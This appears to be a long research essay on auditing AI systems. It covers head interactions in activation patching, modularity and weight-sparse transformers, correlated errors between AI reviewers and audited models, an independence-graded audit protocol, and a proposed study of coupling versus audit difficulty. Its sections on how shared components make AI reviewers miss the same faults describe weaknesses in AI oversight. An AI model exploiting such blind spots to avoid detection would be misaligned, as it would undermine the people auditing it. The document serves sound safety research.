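Curvature here means how far the later layers depart from adding their two inputs. If the layers only added the inputs, the interaction would be zero however far the inputs moved. If they multiplied them, moving the inputs by 2 and 3 would produce an interaction of 6. Prompts that differ very little should therefore produce little interaction, and they did in the experiments. The table shows the rank correlation between the heads' measured and pure effects.

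| Task | How the altered prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Naming the recipient | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.92 |
| Naming the recipient | No name appears twice | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Naming the recipient | No name appears twice | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

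The amount of interaction depends on the prompts as well as the model, since the second and third rows use the same model and task but show different amounts. An auditor could therefore get a reassuringly low figure just by choosing similar prompts. Similar prompts also hide some of the mechanism. When the names only swapped places, the usual ranking missed four heads that help detect the repeated name, including one that ranked second with the other prompts.

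As a safeguard, the auditor can also measure the pure effect, which takes only one more patched run per head. If the two rankings agree, the auditor has some reason to trust results for single heads on those prompts, but neither ranking is enough if they disagree.

### Backup heads

The first study to map the heads used in the recipient task found a group that copies the right name, and a group of backup heads that seemed unimportant until the researchers removed the whole first group. Ablating one head at a time, the standard method today, would probably miss most of the backups.

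Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that four of these backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th of 144 by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by measured effect. However, ranking by pure effect understated the importance of nine heads that help detect the repeated name, placing them between 19th and 139th, while measured effect placed them all in the top 26. The pure effect starts from the altered prompt, where no name is repeated and these heads have nothing to detect.

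You also can't tell from a head's interaction score which other heads it backs up. Three of the four backup heads had almost the same effect whether or not the name-copying group was working, despite their negative interaction with the model as a whole. Another head, with little interaction overall, had an effect of 0.05 in the working model and 0.31 when that group wasn't working. Finding such relationships requires patching heads together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and too many larger groups to test them all.

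Patching the 26 attention heads known to perform the task lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the 26 are working, but push the model towards the wrong name when the 26 are not. An auditor who tested those 118 heads only in a working model would misjudge their effect after a fault elsewhere.

The problem is much smaller in models with designed boundaries. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer and gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or input. Every component still writes to the same residual stream, so a shared channel doesn't by itself make components hard to analyse separately. Researchers use these compiled models to test methods for finding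 circuits, the sets of components that perform a task, but a method that does well on them may still fail on a trained model.

### Synergy between heads

Attention heads can also be statistically coupled. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* recorded how active each head was while a model wrote 100 tokens, then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. In several model families, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. In the one model tracked during training, this pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually. The pattern therefore reflects something the model learned, unlike the propagation cost of 47%.

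Disabling the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than disabling heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to redundant or randomly chosen heads. These effects may have little to do with synergy, because the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, which might matter more, while the random ones came from the whole model. Comparing them with less synergistic heads from the same layers would help settle this.

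### Looking for modules

If training divided a neural network into nearly separate modules, an auditor could check them largely one at a time. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such modules in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons, then compared these sets across tasks.

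Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. When the researchers disabled the neurons for one task, accuracy on other tasks in its domain fell by 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective: disabling them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points within their domain and by less than 0.5 points outside it. Disabling social reasoning neurons had a weaker effect, lowering accuracy by 7.9 points within their domain and 2.0 outside it. GPT-2, which can't do most of the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

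This is good evidence of specialisation in large models, but the modules are far from separate. Even tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times more than chance, since two random selections of 0.1% of the neurons would share about 0.05% of their combined neurons. Han and colleagues chose the neurons with a linear approximation to activation patching, which can overlook neurons that matter only when others fail. Each task also belongs to a single domain, whereas most work an auditor cares about combines several.

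Analyzing neurons one at a time can also hide modules. Suppose one neuron's activity is x + y and another's is x − y, where x serves one function and y another. Disabling either neuron would damage both functions. But half the sum of the two activities is x and half the difference is y, so the functions separate perfectly in different coordinates.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such coordinates. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on 11 tasks from psychology. For two tasks that should need different computations, they scored how far they could disable either one while sparing the other. In a network where most neurons served both tasks, the score was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 after a rotation of the coordinates, and 0.47 after a more flexible linear change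 of coordinates. The same network therefore looks inseparable or fairly modular depending on the units used to measure it, much as merging two agents changed the coupling score of the example system.

In language models, Saha and colleagues found two sets of coordinates that separated grammar from meaning much better than groups of neurons did. Their evidence is that sentences with similar grammar were close together in one set and sentences with similar meaning were close together in the other. However, they didn't disable either set and test what the model could still do. The auditor also has to specify which two functions to separate, so the method can't reveal a function that the auditor hasn't thought of.

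Specialised modules may still be unable to work alone. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided one layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons. During training, they rewarded the network for responding to each image mainly with one group and for using all four groups about equally overall. In the sparse version, only the group that responded most strongly to an image stayed active, while in the dense version all four stayed active.

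Both versions developed specialised groups, such as ones for dogs or vehicles. But when the researchers switched the dense version to one active group per image, its accuracy fell, because the groups had learned to rely on one another. The sparse version worked with one group at a time, with an accuracy of 57.8% against 58.8% for an ordinary network. In the dense version, then, an auditor who saw that a group responded to dogs couldn't assume that it could be checked on its own. These networks were small image classifiers trained with a reward for specialisation, which ordinary training doesn't include, so it is unclear how far the result applies to language models.

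### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also reduce dependence directly by removing most of the connections between a network's parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream.

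They then measured how much of each model was needed for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average value. They defined a circuit's size as the number of weights connecting its parts. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

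This experiment tests almost directly how coupling affects ease of analysis, because the researchers controlled connectivity and compared models of equal ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough for a person to follow completely. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

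Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time interpreting each of three circuits. One circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, averages a signal over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would weaken this signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model failed this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unseen failure is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. However, the researchers didn't time the same work on a dense model, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort sparsity saves.

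Part of the 16-fold difference may also come from measuring circuit size by counting connections. In a dense network, ten neurons that each read ten channels have 100 connections. If each neuron reads only one channel, there are 10. Removing connections therefore lowers the count even if the circuit uses the same number of neurons. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) avoided this problem by counting parts instead of connections. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, but the advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third.

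Drori also found a more serious problem. A small circuit may not show what the model really does. He searched for a circuit that would do a nonsense task, completing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. He found one with about 30 parts and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". In other circuits, some parts worked differently than they did in the full model.

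In a third test, the search used only sentences that named one man and one woman. The full model chose the right pronoun for 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, but many of the circuits almost never did. They probably picked the opposite of the second person's gender. A reader of the post suggested that freezing many parts at once lets the search choose parts whose effects cancel out. If so, these misleading circuits are another result of interaction between parts. Drori attributes the problem to the search method, not sparse training, but it still makes circuit size a poor measure of how easy a model is to audit.

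In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a test closer to checking a system part by part. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule held up reliably.

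| Model | Weights | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Code model from Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general model | Dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one did about six times better. The same automated procedure examined every model, which removes differences between auditors. The gap may arise partly because a single weight in a dense model usually has too little effect to explain, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better in a comparison of weights with similar effects. These results are the best evidence so far that lower connectivity makes the parts of a network easier to check. However, about 90% of the sparse story model's nonzero weights had no reliable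 explanation, and the method would miss weights that can substitute for one another.

Limiting how many neurons are active, instead of how many connections they have, also seems to make a model easier to interpret. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 neurons per layer to be active at each token. A language model described what a sample of neurons responded to, then used the descriptions to predict when each neuron would be active. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons in each layer to predict the stories as well as the dense one.

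Gao and colleagues found that making a model of fixed size sparser, by setting more of its weights to zero, made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers couldn't keep the circuits easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and have begun training sparse models to imitate dense ones so that an investigator can study the copy. In early tests, when they changed the sparse copy's record of which quotation mark was used and carried that change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

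Dense models may not always need this help. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control how an ordinary language model matches verbs to subjects. But this may be an unusually easy case, because measured and pure effects agreed almost perfectly on the same benchmark in GPT-2 small.

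## Measuring how far auditor and audited system fail together

Dependence between the auditor and the audited system affects an audit, as does dependence inside the system. AI models now do much of the reviewing, and a reviewer that goes wrong on the same cases as the system will approve many of its mistakes. Measuring the system alone can't reveal this dependence.

### How correlation weakens a second review

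Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the general formula is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If ρ is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second reviewer then finds 45% of what the first one missed, instead of 90%.

The same formula applies to a reviewer that shares a base model with the system it checks. Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions and gets 10% wrong. The reviewer answers every question itself, also gets 10% wrong, and objects whenever the two answers differ.

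| Share of questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| System wrong, reviewer objects | 9% | 4.5% |
| System wrong, reviewer agrees | 1% | 5.5% |
| System right, reviewer objects | 9% | 4.5% |
| System right, reviewer agrees | 81% | 85.5% |

The correlated reviewer agrees with the system on 91% of questions, while the independent reviewer agrees on 82%, so sharing a model makes the system look better without making it more accurate. An auditor can't detect this from the reviewer's own error rate. If the auditor tested the correlated reviewer on another system's mistakes, they might expect it to catch 90% of this system's mistakes, but it will catch 45%.

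Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones. By a standard formula from survey sampling, n reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. If ρ is 0.5, the equivalent number of independent reviewers never exceeds two, however many are added.

### The independence-graded protocol

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the system, and how hard the evidence is to tamper with. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by a regulator's appointee still gets 0 if the auditor runs the system's own model.

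Shared technology, or "shared substrate", means the components whose failures affect both the auditor and the audited system. These are the base model, its fine-tuning data, the tools and connectors, the guardrails that filter the model's behaviour, and the hosting.

| Grade | What the auditor and the system have in common |
|---|---|
| 0 | Model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
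| 1 | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but with a different model version |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider, with a different model family, vendor and tools |
| 3 | No learned component; the auditor uses models from several vendors plus fixed checks that anyone can rerun, and gets its data separately |

To assign a grade, the auditor lists the components that each side loads when it runs. If either side withholds this information, the grade can't exceed 1. Suppose an outside firm, paid by the operator, reviews the five example agents using tamper-evident logs and a newer version of the agents' model. The audit gets 2 for control, 1 for substrate and 2 for evidence, so its grade is 1. Mixed cases need more judgement because each row combines several components. For example, a reviewer with the same model but its own tools doesn't match any row exactly.

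The evidence for the protocol is a mathematical model, not measurements from real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander set the share of a reviewer's misses caused by shared components at 90%, 70%, 46% and 5% for grades 0 to 3. If the system and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults, the reviewer catches 10%, 29%, 51% and 86% of the faults that the system missed at these grades. The 46% comes from a panel of AI judges and the 5% from a safety engineering standard, while the 90% and 70% are assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating the results as expected detection rates.

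Their own calculations also show that the overall grade can mislead. An internal team with a grade of 1 for control and 3 on the other scales finds and reports at least 51.6% of every type of fault considered. An outside firm with a grade of 2 on every scale has a higher overall grade, but it finds and reports only 45.8% of the type it does worst on. They report only one outside use, by a company that graded its own verification records.

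### Shared components or hard cases?

The protocol's model assumes that reviewers with no shared components fail independently. But such reviewers can miss the same faults simply because those faults are hard, as could happen with the researcher and coder in the example system. Suppose 200 of 1,100 faults are hard, and each reviewer misses 55% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each reviewer then misses 110 faults, or 10%. If their misses among the hard faults are independent, two reviewers both miss about 60 faults, or 5.5%, the same rate that a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would produce.

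A blind spot in a shared component could produce the same figures. Suppose it makes every reviewer miss the same 5.3% of faults, and each reviewer independently misses 5% of the rest. One reviewer again misses 10% of all faults, and two reviewers both miss 5.5%. The table shows the results for more reviewers.

| Reviewers | Missed by all: independent | Missed by all: hard cases | Missed by all: shared blind spot |
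|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.05% | 5.3% |

Adding reviewers helps when they fail together because the cases are hard, but not when they share a blind spot, which calls for a reviewer built on something else. As Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, an auditor can't distinguish these two explanations using data on pairs of reviewers and needs data on groups of at least three. Even that may not be enough, since a fault that nobody could find looks just like a shared blind spot. A better test replaces the shared component with an equally accurate alternative and gives both reviewers the same faults.

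### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make a critical program more reliable, some proposed having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote on each output. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all of them on a million random cases.

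The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults the researchers had examined appeared in programs from both universities.

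These programs had no common code, so the result is strong evidence that a short list of shared components doesn't guarantee independence. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. But the same fault in different programs doesn't always cause failures on the same cases. Four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, yet this fault made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times.

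Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem, and they didn't conclude that multiple versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work that found worthwhile gains in reliability even without independence. But it is hard to know how large the gain is. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

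### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on a leaderboard with 349 models and 60% of the time on one with 71 models. Chance would give 13% and 33%. Agreement was 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company on the larger leaderboard and 2 points higher on the smaller one. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and, on the larger leaderboard, for architecture.

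One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. An auditor who relied on public information about their components would have had no reason to suspect this. However, this measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong, which an auditor also needs to know.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that combines the two, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

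CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would show if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If each model gives one definite answer, the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and every question has k options, it is

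a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, so their expected agreement by chance is 65.3%. If both are wrong on 14 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 10 of those, they agree on 84 questions, including the 74 they both answer correctly. Their CAPA is (0.84 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.54. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

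Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 others had answered questions correctly, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models earn higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

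Researchers compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they think question difficulty explains little of the trend.

### Results with newer models

Models from 2026 show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At those rates, a second judge would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors. The error correlation was about the same for pairs of leading models from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Gemini models (0.40). It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones,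 but the small models were much less accurate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied the panel behind the protocol's 46% figure. The panel's nine judges came from seven model families, but they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges.

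The correlations are well established, but it is unclear what causes them. Both studies tried to separate hard cases from other causes and found that difficulty explained little. Kohli attributed 7% of the accuracy shortfall to it, or 14% with finer categories. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, which may be a poor guide to what models find hard. Hossain and colleagues measured it by how small models performed, and those models' errors were almost unrelated to the leading models' errors. Wrong labels in the test data could also inflate the correlations, because accurate judges would all appear to err on the same mislabelled cases.

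Choosing a reviewer from a different model family may also help less than the protocol assumes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used classifiers to read judgements about true and false claims from the internal activations of 15 open models. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for same-family pairs. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest depend on how often each model is wrong. An accurate reviewer from the same family may therefore be better than a less accurate one from another.

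The protocol's assumptions imply that correlation falls from about 0.68 at grade 1 to 0.43 at grade 2. Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller drop between families, and Hossain and colleagues found no drop between companies. These comparisons are rough because grade 1 also covers shared tools and neither study involved an audit.

An auditor would do better to measure the correlation for the actual pair of systems than to infer it from a list of components, because pairs can differ greatly. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations over 62 tasks, while several other models had correlations of about 0.90 with one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), by contrast, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

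Measuring how often two models make the same errors normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. The auditor gives both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this check could prove it for 2% to 11%. The check misses any error that both models make consistently, so a low result doesn't show that they share few errors.

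### Would a similar reviewer understand the system better?

A reviewer that resembles the system may follow its reasoning more easily or recognise its habits. Some evidence suggests that models can check their own work. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model's verdicts on its own answers scored about 0.89 at separating right from wrong, compared with 0.56 for a simpler baseline and 0.5 for guessing. A DeepSeek model of similar size did much worse. But these results don't show whether a different reviewer would have done better.

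Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, made that comparison with 37 models. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a reviewer accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. For example, if 80% of all answers are right and 90% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 10 points. Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Part of the reason may be that some models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Verifier gain doesn't measure how many correct answers the reviewer rejects.

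*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between a GPT-5.4 reviewer and a fresh session of the model that had produced the work. Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Because the errors were planted, the study can't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make itself. The records of the original model's reviews also lack its raw output.

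A reviewer similar to the system it audits has to be much more accurate overall to make up for a high correlation between their errors. Suppose the system is wrong on 10% of cases. A dissimilar reviewer that is wrong on 20%, with an error correlation of 0.1, would let through errors on 3.2% of cases. A similar reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 would have to be wrong on fewer than 4% of cases to do better.

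To find out whether resemblance itself helps, researchers could have two models, A and B, each review both models' natural errors with the same records and time. The benefit of resemblance is then an interaction, calculated from the share of errors caught:

benefit = [(A on A + B on B) − (A on B + B on A)] / 2

This cancels differences in how good the reviewers are and how hard each model's errors are to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each did worst at catching errors in Gemini's mathematical work, so those errors may just have been harder to find, rather than Gemini having a blind spot for its own mistakes. A positive benefit would support using a similar reviewer only if that reviewer didn't also raise more false alarms. Even then, a more accurate dissimilar reviewer could catch more errors overall.

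## Testing whether a coupling score predicts audit difficulty

Many researchers already assume that coupling makes failures hard to trace. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes tight coupling as a fundamental obstacle to attribution because small errors spread and trigger others until they hide the original one. This assumption may be right, but no published study appears to have tested it by scoring the coupling of many systems and comparing the scores with how hard the systems were to audit. Such a study is feasible but would need far more systems than most attribution benchmarks cover.

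### A study that would answer the question

The researchers would first collect systems that can all attempt the same tasks but come from different teams and frameworks. The systems should resemble those people use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so runs of a hundred steps would be a poor guide to ordinary audits.

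Before any audit starts, the researchers would choose one coupling score, one way of dividing systems into components, and one main outcome. They would then score every system and publish these choices. Otherwise they could too easily find a score that seems to work. In ordinary software, one team collected 70 metrics that might explain why automatic fault localization (finding the faulty code) works better in some cases than others. Even if none of the 70 had any real effect, three or four would probably pass a 5% significance test by chance.

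Next, the researchers would plant faults in components chosen at random. *Who&When Pro* injects errors into successful runs, and they could do the same. Some runs should contain no planted fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms. They should also record how many planted faults cause no failure. If a system's tester catches the obvious errors, only the subtle ones will reach the auditor, and the system will look hard to audit even if the links between its components don't make faults harder to trace.

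Some runs should contain two faults, because we expect coupling to matter most when faults interact. In an experiment with more than 72,000 multiple-fault versions of six ordinary programs, automatic localization generally found at least one fault about as well as usual. But the faults often interfered with one another, which could make a particular fault much easier or harder to find. Researchers should therefore score each fault separately.

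The study also needs natural failures, because results from planted faults may not apply to them. Another team retested ten published claims about which fault localization techniques work best. Seven of the claims held up, at least statistically, on 3,242 artificial faults, but none held up on 323 real faults from the same six programs.

The auditors shouldn't know the coupling scores, and each should get a random mix of systems, with the same time limit and trace format throughout. They also need a written standard for what counts as a fault, because the people studied in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had a subjective and changing sense of what was correct. Each system should attempt each task several times, because runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report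 this divergence and warn that differences of two or three percentage points between agents may be noise.

Finally, the researchers would test whether the coupling score improves on a prediction from simple measures such as lines of code, number of components and trace length. They would fit the formula on systems from some frameworks and test it on systems from others. The test set also has to be large. With 20 held-out systems, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.66, which is too wide to show whether a correlation exists.

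### How many systems

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

systems. For a correlation of 0.3, arctanh(r) is 0.31, so N is about 85. Such a score would explain 9% of the variation in difficulty, which is modest but perhaps useful to someone with many systems to audit. Each control variable adds about one more system, provided the correlation is still 0.3 after controlling for it.

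This assumes that the researchers know exactly how hard each system is to audit, but they can only estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose auditors find the decisive step in 50% of failures on average, and the true rate varies between systems with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The table shows how many systems the study then needs.

| True correlation | Difficulty known exactly | 20 audited runs per system | One audited run per system |
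|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 293 | 2,178 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 129 | 967 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 45 | 347 |

Experts needed 27 minutes per failure to label Who&When. At that rate, auditing 129 systems 20 times each would take about 1,160 hours. That is a lot for human experts but not for AI auditors, so AI auditors could do all the audits and people could do a random subset.

Who&When is too small for this test. Ge and colleagues note that 126 of its 127 systems are separate teams generated on one framework, AG2, but each team contributes only one failure, so by the calculation above the test would need nearly a thousand of them. The teams are also too similar in size to leave much room for coupling to vary. Of the 121 teams that *POIROT* (2026) used to test an attribution method, 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four.

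### Why more traces don't replace more systems

TraceElephant has 220 failed runs, but they come from three systems and so provide only three coupling scores. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant. Larger collections also cover few systems. According to *ASCon* (2026), Aegis-Bench has over 9,000 runs from six systems, and TracerTraj also covers six. With six points, the correlation has to exceed 0.81.

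Runs of the same system resemble one another, so each new run adds less information than a run of a new system would. The formula for reviewers with correlated errors applies here, with runs in place of reviewers. Under the assumptions in the table, the correlation between runs of the same system is 0.09, so TraceElephant's 220 runs provide about as much information as 29 independent runs, and Aegis-Bench's 9,000 runs about as much as 66. Even nine million runs of six systems would be equivalent to fewer than 67. Standard corrections for this correlation also become unreliable when there are few groups, which here are systems. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

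*PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons involving multi-agent systems, but they come from only eight studies, which leaves about six degrees of freedom. The estimated effect was −0.195, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of −0.298 to −0.092. Correcting for the small number of studies widened the interval to between −0.323 and −0.067. Under a more conservative assumption about how strongly results within a study are correlated, the interval's upper end rose just above zero.

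### Other explanations for a correlation

Even with enough systems, a correlation could have causes other than coupling, such as code size or trace length. Agents that depend on one another may exchange more messages, and a longer trace gives an auditor more places to look for the error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that in Who&When, runs of the generated systems have at most ten turns, while runs of Magentic-One average 52. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate the effect of trace length from that of architecture.

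Researchers can separate the effects of coupling and trace length by checking whether coupling still predicts difficulty among traces of similar length. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a comparable test, which predicted whether SWE-Agent runs would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, features of the step pattern scored 0.790 and length alone scored 0.659. Adding length to those features didn't help. The effect of length can also depend on the task. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that length helped to detect failures in airline customer service (0.740) but not in retail (0.456), where failed runs were slightly shorter. A single adjustment for all tasks would therefore be wrong for both. As with code size, adjusting for length could also remove part of the effect of coupling, so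 the study should report results with and without the adjustment.

The position of the fault also affects how hard a system appears to audit. In data from Naagarajan and Streif, a rule that always named the last step as the fault was right 67% to 96% of the time. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule of this kind from the auditor's accuracy. Without this correction, a system whose runs tend to stop right after the fault would look easy to audit.

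Observability is easier to control. The researchers can record every system with the same tool, then give some auditors the full record and others a record without the agents' inputs. This would also help show why coupling matters, if it does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists three reasons people can't find the agent that caused a failure: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or there is no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. It attributes the first two to record-keeping, though that seems optimistic for the second. Better logging would solve most of the problem if coupling predicts difficulty only when records are poor, but it won't be enough if coupling still predicts difficulty when auditors have full records.

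The record also has to have the same layout for every system, because layout can affect the auditor's accuracy. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the same auditing model's step-level accuracy on the generated Who&When failures rose from 46.4% to 55.2% when the trace was turned into a graph it could navigate.

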